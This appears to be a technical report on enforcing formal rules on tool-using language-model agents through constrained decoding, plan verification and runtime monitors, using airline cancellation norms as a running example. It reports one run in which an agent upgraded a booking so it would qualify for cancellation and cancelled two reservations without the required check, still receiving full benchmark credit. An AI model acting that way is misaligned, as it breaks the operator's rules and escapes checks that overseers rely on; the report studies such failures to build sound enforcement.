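# Constrained Decoding, Pre-Execution Verification and Runtime Enforcement of Agent Norms

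## Agents, norms and the three places a check can sit

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are functions that query a database, change a booking, send a message or move money. After receiving a request, the model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, receives the result, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Companies use agents for customer service, software work and other jobs in which some actions are hard to undo, and they usually have rules about those actions. For example, an airline may forbid its agent to cancel a booking once the passenger has flown part of it.

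The usual way to impose such a rule is to write it into the model's instructions in ordinary language, and the model mostly complies. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 70% of a set of simulated customer-service tasks when it had an airline's policy in its instructions and no other safeguard.

The alternative is to write the rule as a formula over the agent's actions and have a separate program check it. A *norm* is such a rule, stating what an agent must, must not or may do. The program can check the norm while the model is generating text (constrained decoding), when the agent has a finished plan (pre-execution verification), or each time the agent is about to act (runtime enforcement). All three need a description of how an agent runs, a language for norms, and care in saying what a guarantee means.

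### The agent loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the model's instructions list tools, part of the text can be a *tool call*, a short structured record containing a function's name and arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with the reservation number RES123. The call has no effect until software runs it.

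Kamath and colleagues describe the whole cycle with five rules. *Infer* runs the model on its current prompt. *Invoke* applies when the output contains a tool call. The runtime, which is the program around the model, extracts the call and copies it into the prompt. *Execute* runs the tool, which returns a result and may alter a database. *Feedback* appends the result to the prompt, and the cycle returns to *infer*. *Terminate* applies when the output contains no tool call, and sends the output to the user as the answer.

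Execute is the only one of the five steps that interacts with the outside world. A check can prevent harm by stopping a call before this step, but a later check can only report the harm or help repair it.

The cycle produces a record, or *trace*, which *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) represents as a sequence of triples, each containing the tool, the arguments and the result. Most norms that matter for agents concern the whole trace, because a call that is harmless in one session can be a violation in another, depending on what came before it.

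### Where the checks sit

Constrained decoding works inside infer. Before the software picks the next token, a filter sets to zero the probability of every token that would break a formal constraint, so the forbidden text is never generated. The call is still incomplete then, so the filter can use only the partial text and the trace.

Pre-execution verification requires the agent to write a *plan*, with branches if necessary, before it runs any tools. A verifier then checks every path through the plan and rejects the plan if any path violates a norm. The verifier can examine all of the agent's intended actions, but not their results.

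Runtime enforcement sits between invoke and execute. A program, the *monitor*, takes each complete call, compares it with the trace and the current state of the world, and stops or changes the call if running it would violate a norm. The monitor can use the actual results of earlier calls, but what the agent will do next is still unknown.

Some of the literature divides the field differently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, distinguishes pre-execution, runtime and post-hoc verification, and counts 15, 8 and 6 studies respectively (the rest have no definite timing). It classifies Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, as runtime verification, although with some models Agent-C intervenes while a call is still being written. Generation arguably deserves its own category, because a filter on tokens changes what the model writes,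 whereas a monitor only decides whether a finished call may run. Post-hoc verification is useful for audits, but it reads the trace after the session is over, when the calls have already been executed.

### Three norms for one cancellation

The running example is a customer-service agent for an airline. A customer asks it to cancel a reservation and refund the money. The setting comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer, and from its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025). Under the benchmark's airline policy the agent may cancel only a whole trip that the passenger has not flown, and refunds go to the original payment method. Three norms capture what matters here:

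- **N1.** Never cancel before a check has confirmed that the passenger has flown no flight in the reservation.
- **N2.** After cancelling, send the customer a confirmation before the session ends.
- **N3.** Refund only to the original payment method.

N1 and N3 follow the benchmark policy. N2 is an addition modelled on an example norm from He and colleagues, which requires a confirmation after every write to the database.

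The booking software does not enforce N1, so if the agent calls the cancellation tool without first looking at the flights, the cancellation goes through. He and colleagues describe a run in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent, which used the model GPT-5.4-mini, looked up the details, upgraded one booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, and cancelled both without running the flown-status check. The benchmark gave full credit because it compares the final database with the expected one, and the expected outcome was two cancellations, so the violation shows only in the trace.

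To check a norm against a trace, a machine needs the norm written in a formal language for sequences. The language used here is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), LTLf dates to a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi and has the same operators as Pnueli's older linear temporal logic, which describes infinite sequences. The finite version suits agents better because every session ends.

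An LTLf formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each position of the trace. Take one reservation and one tool call per position, and let *cancel* be true where the agent cancels, *clear* where the flown-status check returns "no flight flown", and *confirm* where the agent sends the confirmation. Formulas combine with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Two further operators refer to later positions:

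- X φ ("next") is true at a position if there is a following position and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a position if ψ is true there or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that one.

The remaining operators are abbreviations. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) defines F φ ("eventually") as true U φ, and G φ ("always") as ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds at every position from the current one on. N1 also needs "weak until". *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) defines φ W ψ to require that φ hold until ψ does or until the trace ends, which is equivalent to (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

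With these the norms become short:

- N1: ¬cancel W clear
- N2: G(cancel → F confirm)
- N3: G(refund → original)

In N3, *refund* is true when the agent issues a refund, and *original* is true when the payment method in that call is the one used to pay for the booking.

N1 needs W rather than an ordinary U because U would require a successful flown-status check in every session, even one in which the customer only asks about baggage. In N2, "eventually" also includes the present position, but no single call both cancels and confirms, so the confirmation has to come after the cancellation.

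LTLf's fixed list of propositions causes a problem when the customer has two reservations. The proposition *clear* does not record which reservation was checked, so a check on one would allow the agent to cancel the other. He and colleagues avoid this by writing N1 in first-order logic, which can quantify over calls. Their rule requires every cancellation call to be preceded by a flown-status call with the same reservation number and the result "true". LTLf can achieve the same effect with a separate set of propositions for each reservation.

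Even then, LTLf cannot express some patterns, such as requiring a supervisor's approval for every second refund. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes that LTLf is strictly weaker than regular expressions.

### The automaton for N1 and N2

The traces that satisfy an LTLf formula form a regular language, as *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) states. Each formula therefore has a finite *automaton*, a finite set of states with transitions between them, that reads a trace one step at a time and accepts it exactly when it satisfies the formula. The current state holds all the information about earlier steps that is needed to check the rest of the trace, so a program can update the state after each call instead of re-evaluating the formula over the whole trace.

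*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives a doubly exponential worst-case blow-up for translating a formula into an automaton. For N1 and N2 together, four states are enough.

| State | *clear* | *cancel* | *confirm* | Any other call | May the session end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked (start) | Checked | Dead | Unchecked | Unchecked | Yes |
| Checked | Checked | Confirmation owed | Checked | Checked | Yes |
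| Confirmation owed | Confirmation owed | Confirmation owed | Checked | Confirmation owed | No |
| Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead | No |

"Any other call" includes a flown-status check with a bad result, which leaves the automaton in "unchecked".

In a session that goes well, the agent looks up the reservation (unchecked), runs the flown-status check and gets "no flight flown" (checked), cancels (confirmation owed), sends the confirmation (checked again) and stops. In the run that He and colleagues describe, the agent's first cancellation takes it from "unchecked" to "dead". A *dead state* is one from which no continuation can comply, so sending a confirmation afterwards would not help.

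The session must not end in either the "dead" or the "confirmation owed" state, but the two states call for different treatment. N1 is a *safety norm*, meaning that every violation occurs at a definite step, here the cancellation, which a program can block. N2 has no such step. Cancelling creates a *pending obligation*, a duty that has been triggered but not yet met. The agent could still send the confirmation after any number of unrelated calls, so N2 is violated only if the session ends without it.

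Kamath and colleagues accordingly define a trace as compliant as long as some continuation of it would satisfy the norm, so a session with a confirmation outstanding still complies and a session in the dead state does not. They add an end event to the trace so that the program can check separately whether the agent may stop now. The report discusses later which norms over several steps a check can enforce.

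### Why N3 needs the database

As a formula N3 is the simplest of the three, with no ordering in it. The difficulty is in the proposition *original*.

Suppose two customers each ask for a refund to a PayPal account, and the agent makes the same calls in the same order for both. One paid by PayPal and the other by credit card. An automaton over action names receives the same input in both sessions, so it must return the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Adding the refund call's arguments does not help, because they identify the destination account, while the original payment method is in the booking record.

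So the value has to come from outside the sequence of actions. Agent-C gets it through a projection function, a small read-only query that the tool's developer supplies. For this norm, the function takes an order and a payment method and returns whether that method was used to pay for that order. Once Agent-C has this answer, the rest of N3 is trivial to check.

Kamath and colleagues tested the case with a script from the retail half of τ-bench. The retail policy is slightly looser than N3 and also allows a refund to an existing gift card. The simulated customer had paid by credit card, wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the policy in its instructions, tried to issue it. With the check in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

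A monitor can query the record at the moment of the refund, and so can a check on a call that the model has just written. A plan verifier can establish less because it works before any query has returned. It can show at most that every path through the plan looks up the payment method and compares it before refunding, and even that depends on a correct description of what the lookup tool returns (a *tool contract*).

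### Sound and complete

A check is *sound* if it blocks every behaviour that violates the formal norm, and *complete* if it allows every behaviour that complies. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A monitor that refuses every cancellation is sound for N1 but useless to the customer, and a monitor that approves everything is complete. A monitor is both sound and complete for N1 and N2 if it refuses a call exactly when the automaton would enter the dead state, and refuses to close a session while a confirmation is outstanding.

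Authors use these words differently, especially "completeness". He and colleagues write that verification may be incomplete, meaning that some norms are still unproved when the planner runs out of retries, even if the verifier has blocked nothing wrongly. Dantas and colleagues use "completeness" in one place for whether the formulas cover everything the operator wanted, and in another for how much of an agent's possible behaviour a check examines in advance. It is therefore unclear which sense applies in their conclusion that no existing approach combines soundness, completeness, scalability and two other virtues. The use of "soundness" varies less. Kamath and colleagues' soundness theorem states that if a trace complies and the procedure returns a tool call, the trace still complies after that call is added, which matches the sense used here.

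Soundness and completeness are properties that one proves, but experiments report rates, and two of these recur. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent violated no formal norm. *Safe success* is the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly with no violation. Safe success is the more informative measure, because an agent that does nothing has perfect conformance. The labels again vary between papers. Kamath and colleagues use "utility" to mean safe success, while He and colleagues use it to mean task completion, with or without violations. The difference can be large. He and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no check in place, completed 48% of the airline tasks but only 34% without a violation.

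### Preventing a violation or responding to it

Research on norms for software agents is older than language models. The field of normative multi-agent systems studies groups of programs that act under explicit rules, and it distinguishes two ways to uphold those rules. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) calls them *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, and *enforcement*, which responds after a monitor detects a violation or a fulfilment. The usual response to a violation is a sanction. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes the difference in terms of the paths a system can take. Regimentation removes some paths, and with them some of the agents' autonomy, while sanctions leave every path open but discourage the bad ones.

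The term "runtime enforcement" can be misleading. For a language-model agent, it means blocking a call before it runs, which is regimentation in the older terms. Constrained decoding and rejecting a plan are also regimentation. Detection and response corresponds to post-hoc verification, where a human or another program deals with what the check finds.

*Governing Governance* (2017) names two drawbacks of regimentation: somebody has to be able to build the hard constraint, and the constraint leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. The first is a small problem for tool calls, since every call already passes through software that can refuse it. The second still applies. If the flight-status service is down and the agent cannot run its check, N1 blocks every cancellation, including those that any human clerk would grant. Still, prevention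 looks like the better choice for N1 and N3, because a refund to the wrong account may be impossible to recover and a language model cannot be fined. Prevention suits N2 less well, because refusing calls will not make the model send a confirmation.

### The formula and the norm behind it

Any guarantee from one of the three checks is about the formula, which may misstate the norm the operator had in mind.

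The errors can be as small as a misread "unless". In ordinary English, N1 is "do not cancel unless a check has come back clear". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) shows GPT-4o mistranslating an aerospace requirement of this kind by treating "unless" as a simple negation and leaving out the until operator. A similar mistake with N1 might give G(cancel → clear), which requires the cancellation and the check to be the same step. No step is both, so a monitor with this formula would be sound but would block every cancellation. G(cancel → F clear) is too permissive, because it accepts an agent that cancels first and checks afterwards.

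Dantas and colleagues cite results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems. GPT-4o produced well-formed output in 96.1% of cases but output with the right meaning in only 24.8%; the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2% on meaning. These percentages are not reliable estimates for LTLf or for current models, since a planning problem differs from a norm and is usually longer, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The gap between well-formed and correct output probably does carry over. Non-specialists cannot see this gap because, as *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out, judging whether a valid formula has the intended meaning takes training in formal methods.

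There is, however, some evidence that a model can write usable norms. Kamath et al. had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the norms for the retail tasks from the policy text. Its formulas differed from the hand-written ones, mostly by including unnecessary checks, but an agent achieved the same conformance and safe success with either set. The test covered only one domain and one small agent model. He et al. had a model draft the formulas, then went through the policy by hand, clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and left 24 formulas for the airline benchmark. They still found and corrected mis-encoded norms later, while auditing their results.

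## How constrained decoding removes forbidden tokens during generation

Constrained decoding does not require retraining the model. It changes only how the decoder, the software surrounding the model, picks the next token.

### One decoding step

Suppose the model has an input *x*, which includes its instructions and the trace, and has so far written the tokens y₁ … yₜ₋₁, or *y* for short. Let *L* be the set of complete outputs that the constraint accepts. The next token then comes about in four steps:

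1. The model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p(v | x, y) that add up to one.
2. A checker works out the set C(y) of tokens that can still lead to an accepted output. A token v is in C(y) if some string in *L* begins with *y* followed by v.
3. The decoder gives every token outside C(y) probability zero.
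4. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and picks a token from them.

As a formula, the new distribution is

q(v | x, y) = p(v | x, y) / Σ p(u | x, y) for v in C(y), and 0 for every other v,

where the sum runs over all tokens u in C(y). Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026), in *SEM-CTRL*, define both the set and the distribution in this way. In code, the decoder usually replaces the forbidden scores with minus infinity before the softmax, which takes care of steps 3 and 4 together.

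*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, describes a robot planner and gives the example of a drone that must not visit landmark A before landmark B. After writing "Goto", the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to A, 0.19 to B, 0.04 to D and 0.02 to everything else. Going to A first would put the automaton in a state from which it cannot accept, so the decoder sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.25. This raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16, and B is still almost five times as likely as D.

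Because C(y) is defined by looking ahead, it can exclude a token that breaks no rule by itself, if no accepted output begins with y followed by that token. If the checker computes C(y) exactly, the decoder always has at least one token to choose from, and any output that reaches its proper end is in *L*. Every string in *L* that the model could have written without masking is still possible. In the terms of the previous section, exact masking is therefore sound and complete for the formula, provided nothing cuts the output short. Masking does change the probabilities of compliant outputs relative to each other, which affects the quality of the plans.

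### Form from a grammar, order from an automaton

The mask's guarantee depends on the choice of *L*. The most familiar choice is a grammar for tool calls. A call is usually written in JSON, a text format with named fields and nested brackets. A context-free grammar describes such formats with rules that can refer to themselves. In the field for the tool's name, the grammar allows only tokens that continue the name of an existing tool, and in the argument field for a date, it allows only a date. The result always parses, and developers rarely have to write such grammars from scratch. Albinhassan and colleagues, for example, generated their JSON grammar automatically with a Python parsing library.

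A grammar of this kind permits an unchecked cancellation, because `cancel_reservation` with the number RES123 is well formed whether or not the agent has looked at the flights. To enforce N1, the decoder also needs a constraint on the order of the calls, which the automaton compiled from the LTLf formula provides. Before generation starts, a program searches backwards from the automaton's accepting states and marks every state that can reach one. The unmarked states are dead. During generation, the decoder allows an action only if its transition leads to a marked state.

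The grammar's state updates after every token, while the norm automaton's state updates only after a complete action. The decoder tracks both states and allows a token only if neither constraint rules it out.

### Writing a cancellation plan under N1 and N2

Suppose the agent now writes a plan for the customer who wants to cancel. No tool has run yet, so the decoder doesn't have the result of the flown-status check. The plan language has to allow for either result, for example with a step `check_or_stop`, which runs the check and ends the session unless the answer is "no flight flown". Later steps run only after a clear result, so the decoder can treat `check_or_stop` as *clear*.

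| Step just written | State of the automaton | What the decoder masks next |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Unchecked | `cancel` |
| `look_up` | Unchecked | `cancel` |
| `check_or_stop` | Checked | Nothing |
| `cancel` | Confirmation owed | End of plan, `check_or_stop` |
| `confirm` | Checked | Nothing |

In the first two rows, the mask enforces N1. The model can't write `cancel` until the check is in the plan, even if it gives `cancel` a probability of 0.9.

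After the cancellation, the automaton is in the state "confirmation owed", from which no ordinary step leads to the dead state. A decoder that looked only for dead states would therefore mask nothing, and the model could end the plan in violation of N2. The definition of C(y) prevents this if the decoder treats "end of plan" as a token like any other. That token may then come next only if the plan written so far is a complete string in *L*, which means that the automaton is in an accepting state. "Confirmation owed" is not an accepting state, so the decoder masks "end of plan". It must also mask `check_or_stop`, which might end the session with the confirmation still outstanding.

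Masking the end of the plan prevents the model from finishing until it has written `confirm`, but doesn't force it to write `confirm`, because it can go on adding lookups. A decoder can therefore partly enforce pending obligations, which a program that only refuses calls cannot do. Albinhassan and colleagues handle the end of an output in the same way. Their decoder stops when the end token is the only valid token left, or when the model picks it from several valid ones.

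### Tokens that straddle action names

So far the model has written in whole steps, but real models write in tokens, whose boundaries need not match those of action names. A tokenizer might split `cancel_reservation` into `cancel`, `_reserv` and `ation`, and another token might contain the end of a name together with the bracket and quotation mark that follow it. A checker can handle both cases by running each candidate token through the grammar one character at a time, starting from the current position, and keeping the token if the grammar accepts every character. If a name ends partway through the token, the norm automaton makes its transition at that point, and the remaining characters must be valid in the new state.

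Tool names that begin the same way cause a different problem. Suppose the airline also has a tool called `cancel_seat_request`, which needs no check. The decoder then has to allow `cancel` even in the unchecked state, because a permitted call may begin that way, and it can block the forbidden call only at `_reserv`. A model that was about to cancel the reservation has already written `cancel` and must complete the call as `cancel_seat_request`, which complies with N1 but which nobody requested.

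Wu and colleagues avoid some of this by testing whole actions. Their planner writes a complete string such as "Goto A_landmark", and the automaton checks which state it leads to. If that state is dead, the decoder sets the action's probability to zero and samples again. When a single token decides between the actions, this produces the same distribution as masking every forbidden action in advance, and the checker tests only the actions the model samples.

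A decoder that masks in advance has to classify every token in the vocabulary at each step, and many models have more than 100,000 tokens. With a finite automaton, the set of allowed tokens depends only on the current state, so a program can compute every mask beforehand, store one bit per token and state, and look up the masks during generation. For 128,000 tokens and the four states of N1 and N2, the masks take up 64 kilobytes. An automaton with 354 states would need about 5.7 megabytes. The true figures are higher, because a character-level automaton also has states for half-written names, but they remain small compared with the size of the model.

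Grammars with nesting are harder to handle because the set of allowed tokens can depend on all the brackets that are still open, and there can be any number of them. An engine can still precompute which tokens are valid or invalid regardless of the open brackets, and check only the rest during generation. It can also reduce the delay by preparing the mask while the model computes the next scores, since the mask depends on the tokens already written and not on those scores.

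### How large the automaton can grow

The table of masks is practical only if the automaton is small enough. In the worst case, its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the translation has two stages and each can increase the number of states exponentially. A formula of length n may first require a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once, with about 2ⁿ states. Generation needs a deterministic automaton, which is in only one state at a time, and the conversion may create a state for every set of the original states. With n = 5, the first stage gives about 32 states and the second up to 2³², or more than four billion.

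Norms used in practice are usually far from this limit. Wu and colleagues tested their planner on tasks that combine a goal, such as visiting a list of rooms in any order, with up to five constraints. The automata averaged 354 states and about 21,200 transitions for the drone tasks, and 338 states and about 26,300 transitions for a robot arm that sorts blocks. Much of this size probably comes from the goals. An automaton that checks whether the drone has visited every one of eight rooms has to distinguish 256 possible sets of visited rooms.

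In customer service, the number of states grows with the number of reservations, because N1 and N2 need a copy for each one. Each copy has three live states and one dead state. A joint automaton for ten reservations would need a live state for every combination, which makes 3¹⁰ or 59,049, whereas ten separate automata have 40 states in total. The decoder can run the ten side by side and allow a token only if all of them allow it.

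But separate automata can miss a conflict between norms. For example, one norm might require a confirmation after every cancellation, while another forbids all messages to customers who have opted out of them. After a cancellation for a customer who has opted out, each automaton can still reach an accepting state, but no continuation satisfies both norms. The joint automaton would therefore mask the cancellation, whereas separate automata would allow it and leave the decoder with no way to send the required confirmation without violating the other norm. Independent copies of N1 and N2 cannot conflict in this way, so separate automata for them mask the same tokens as the joint automaton would.

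### What masking added to a robot planner

SELP is the most complete test of using an LTL automaton to constrain a decoder for plans. Its planner is Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on tens of thousands of efficient plans. A second fine-tuned model translates the user's command into many candidate LTL formulas. SELP groups the logically equivalent candidates and chooses a formula from the largest group. The decoder then uses the automaton for that formula to mask any planner action that would violate the formula.

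The tests had 500 tasks in each of two simulated settings, one with a drone in a building with twelve rooms and the other with a robot arm moving sixteen blocks from racks to boxes. A plan counted as safe if it satisfied the whole specification, including the goal, so this measure is close to the share of plans that were both safe and successful.

| Method | Drone: safe plans | Drone: planning time | Robot arm: safe plans | Robot arm: planning time |
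|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |

Masking raised the share of safe plans by 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the robot arm, but roughly doubled the planning time. It also made the drone's safe plans 7.6% slower to carry out. Exhaustive search through the automaton did worse than SELP only because it often hit the 300-second time limit. Safety Chip, an earlier system, also uses an automaton, but it prompts GPT-4 to analyse each violation and write a new step. Its longer planning times suggest that masking is faster than prompting the model again, although the comparison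 is imperfect because the two systems use different models and only SELP's was trained on such tasks.

About 5% of the plans failed, partly because some commands were translated into the wrong formula. Even if masking is sound, a decoder enforces a wrong formula as strictly as a right one. The formula was wrong for 2.0% of the drone commands and 4.8% of the commands to the robot arm, which could account for most of the failures with the arm but fewer than half of those with the drone. Wu and colleagues do not explain the rest. Some plans may have ended too early, because the algorithm masks actions that lead to a dead state, but its description includes no rule against stopping in a state that is not yet accepting.

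Even with the full mask, the version without fine-tuning visited all the required places in only 84.6% of the drone tasks. This is further evidence that a mask can keep a planner out of dead states but doesn't ensure that it reaches an accepting one.

### When the constraint depends on the state of the world

The drone's automaton reads place names, which appear in the text of the plan. Other constraints depend on facts that are not in the text, so the decoder has to get them from another source.

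SEM-CTRL identifies forbidden tokens using answer set grammars, which are context-free grammars with logical conditions attached to the rules, and a list of background facts. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the rule for "pick up" carries the condition that the robot's hand is empty. For each candidate token, a logic solver tests whether at least one partial reading of the output can be extended without breaking a condition. Answer set grammars can express constraints that finite automata and context-free grammars cannot, such as requiring three kinds of symbol to occur equally often. However, the check takes exponential time in the worst case, and someone with the right training has to write the conditions.

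Albinhassan and colleagues distinguish *validity*, which the mask guarantees, from *correctness*. A plan that picks up a block and puts it down again forever is valid but never solves the task. They therefore add a tree search that tries different valid continuations and scores them by how well they solve the task. They report that, with both the mask and the search, models with as few as 1 billion parameters did better than o1-preview, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles, JSON and planning. Those are older reasoning models, and the result is due to the search as well as the mask, so it is weak evidence of what masking alone would do for a customer-service agent.

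A solver can keep track of Blocksworld because the starting position is known and every move has one fixed effect. A robot in a house is less predictable. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies masking to navigation models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements as tokens. The rules are about positions, such as staying out of a hazardous area, but a token like "move ahead" doesn't specify a position. SafeDec therefore needs an approximate model of the robot's dynamics to predict the next position for each candidate movement. It then checks the path up to that point against a formula in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL and describes quantities that vary over time.

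One of SafeDec's rules has the same form as N1. The robot must avoid one region until it has reached another, or avoid it for ever, just as the agent must not cancel until the check is clear. SafeDec has no counterpart to N2 because it accepts only safety rules, which excludes any rule that something must eventually happen.

SafeDec has a hard and a soft version. The hard version sets a movement's score to minus infinity if the predicted path breaks the rule. The soft version computes a number r, positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if it does not, and adds β·exp(α·r) to the movement's score, where α and β set the strength of the effect. The soft version never reduces a movement's probability to zero, so it cannot guarantee that the robot follows the rule, but the robot can still choose a movement that was wrongly predicted to break it. In 200 simulated episodes, Kapoor and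 colleagues compared both versions with the unmodified model SPOC and with a filter that replaces unsafe movements with preset safe ones.

| Method | Avoid hazards: rule kept | Avoid hazards: task done | Stay in allowed area: rule kept | Stay in allowed area: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC alone | 72% | 82.5% | 78% | 81.5% |
| Filter | 97% | 72% | 100% | 72% |
| Hard masking | 97% | 72.5% | 100% | 76.5% |
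| Soft version | 93% | 76% | 95.4% | 80.2% |

Hard masking and the filter kept the rules equally often, as expected, since both block any action that the dynamics model predicts will break a rule. Masking might finish more tasks because it falls back on the model's own next choice instead of a preset movement. But its lead in task completion was 4.5 points in one setting and half a point in the other, which could be chance with 200 episodes. The improvement in rule-keeping over SPOC alone is too large to be chance. Kapoor and colleagues also tested SafeDec on two other navigation models, PoliFormer and Flare.

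The proof that hard masking is sound assumes an exact dynamics model. In the 3% of episodes where the robot still entered a hazardous area, the model's prediction was probably wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, describes the guarantee of such methods as "narrow but strong" because it holds relative to the encoded constraint and the interface.

N3 poses the same problem in customer service because it depends on the booking record. When the model writes a refund call mid-session, the decoder can query the record on reaching the payment argument and allow only the tokens of the right identifier.

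If the plan is written before any tool has run, the decoder has no value to look up yet. The grammar could instead force the refund step to refer to "the payment method returned by step 1" and exclude any literal account number. This would enforce N3 as long as step 1 returns the original payment method.

### Budgets that cut the output short

Every real decoder has a token limit. If the output reaches that limit between the cancellation and the confirmation, it stops in a state that the automaton does not accept, even though the mask allowed each token. The simplest safeguard is to discard any plan that has not reached an accepting state and start again.

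A decoder can also plan for the step limit. For each state s, let d(s) be the smallest number of steps from s to an accepting state. For N1 and N2, d is 0 for "unchecked" and "checked", 1 for "confirmation owed" and infinite for "dead". The decoder allows a step to a state t only if at least d(t) steps remain afterwards. If the starting state satisfies this condition, so does every later one, because a state at distance d > 0 has a successor at distance d − 1. The output therefore reaches an accepting state within the limit.

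Suppose the limit is four steps and the model has written `look_up`, `check_or_stop` and another `look_up`. One step is left. Cancelling would use that step and lead to "confirmation owed", with no step left to send the confirmation, so the decoder masks `cancel`. The plan ends within its limit and complies with both norms, but the customer still has the reservation. In practice the decoder has to measure distance in tokens, since a confirmation message may take several dozen.

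The same distances are useful in beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at once and drops the weakest at each step. Each partial output has its own automaton state, and the decoder can rank the outputs by a combination of the model's probability and the distance to acceptance. A wider beam is more likely to contain an output that is both compliant and natural, but the model has to score more sequences at each step.

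### Access to the scores

Each of these methods needs to change the model's probabilities before the software picks a token. Kapoor and colleagues list the dynamics model and access to the scores as SafeDec's two requirements. A company has this access if it runs an open model on its own machines, but not if it rents a model through an interface that returns only finished text.

Some interfaces accept a JSON schema and apply the corresponding mask on the provider's side, which guarantees the form of a call. An agent's runtime can use this to enforce part of N1 by changing the list of tools it sends with each request. While the automaton is in "unchecked", the runtime leaves `cancel_reservation` off the list, and the provider's grammar then excludes the name. If the interface also has a setting that forces the model to call a tool, the runtime can turn it on while a confirmation is outstanding,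 so that the model cannot stop without making a call. Neither method works inside a plan that the model writes in a single response, because the list of tools cannot change partway through. In that case the runtime has to wait for the text, check it and request a new version if the check fails, as Safety Chip does with GPT-4.

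## How constrained decoding changes the plans a model writes

A planner with an exact mask never completes a plan that violates the norm. But its plans can be much worse than those an operator would get by letting the model write freely and discarding any plans that broke the norm, because the mask allows any token that leaves a compliant ending possible, however unlikely the model is to write one.

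### Masking and conditioning

Suppose an operator does let the model write freely, throws away every plan that violates a norm and keeps the first one that complies. This is *rejection sampling*. A compliant plan w then comes out with probability

P(w | compliant) = p(w) / Z,

where p(w) is the model's own probability for the plan and Z is the total probability of all compliant plans. If the model rates one compliant plan ten times as likely as another, that ratio survives. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, take this distribution as the target for any constrained decoder.

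To sample from it one token at a time, the decoder needs a quantity h(y), the probability that the model ends up with a compliant plan if it continues from the partial plan y without a mask. For an allowed next token v, with sums over all allowed tokens u, the masking rule from the previous section and the conditional rule are:

- Masking: q(v | y) = p(v | y) / Σ p(u | y)
- Conditioning: q*(v | y) = p(v | y) · h(yv) / Σ p(u | y) · h(yu)

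*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the second rule from Bayes' theorem. Masking is the special case in which the decoder replaces every nonzero h with 1. The two rules agree when h is the same for every allowed token, for instance when the model almost always complies anyway.

Computing h exactly is infeasible for a real model. The norm automaton determines which continuations comply, but a neural network computes their probabilities from the whole text so far, so the decoder would have to run the model on every possible continuation.

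### A compliant plan that the model rates as unlikely

Suppose the customer wants to cancel a reservation and the planner's instructions don't mention N1 or N2. The planner starts with `look_up` (A) with probability 0.8 and with `check_or_stop` (B) with probability 0.2. After A, it writes `cancel` next with probability 0.99, which violates N1, and anything else it might write complies. After B, it always cancels. It then sends the confirmation with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it ends the plan without one, which violates N2.

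| First step | Model's probability | Chance of complying afterwards | Product | Share under masking | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 80% | 4.3% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 20% | 95.7% |

Either first step can lead to a compliant plan, so the mask allows both, and 80% of the plans start with A. The correct share is 0.008/0.188, or about 4%. After A, the mask removes `cancel`, and the decoder multiplies the remaining 1% of the probability by 100. If most of that 1% is the end of the plan, the agent usually looks up the booking and stops, which satisfies both norms but doesn't help the customer. A decoder that always picks the most probable token does even worse, because it starts every plan with A.

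At each step, masking divides a plan's probability by the share of probability that the mask keeps. This multiplies the probability of plans starting with A by 100 and that of plans starting with B by 1.1. Masking therefore favours the plans along which it removed the most probability.

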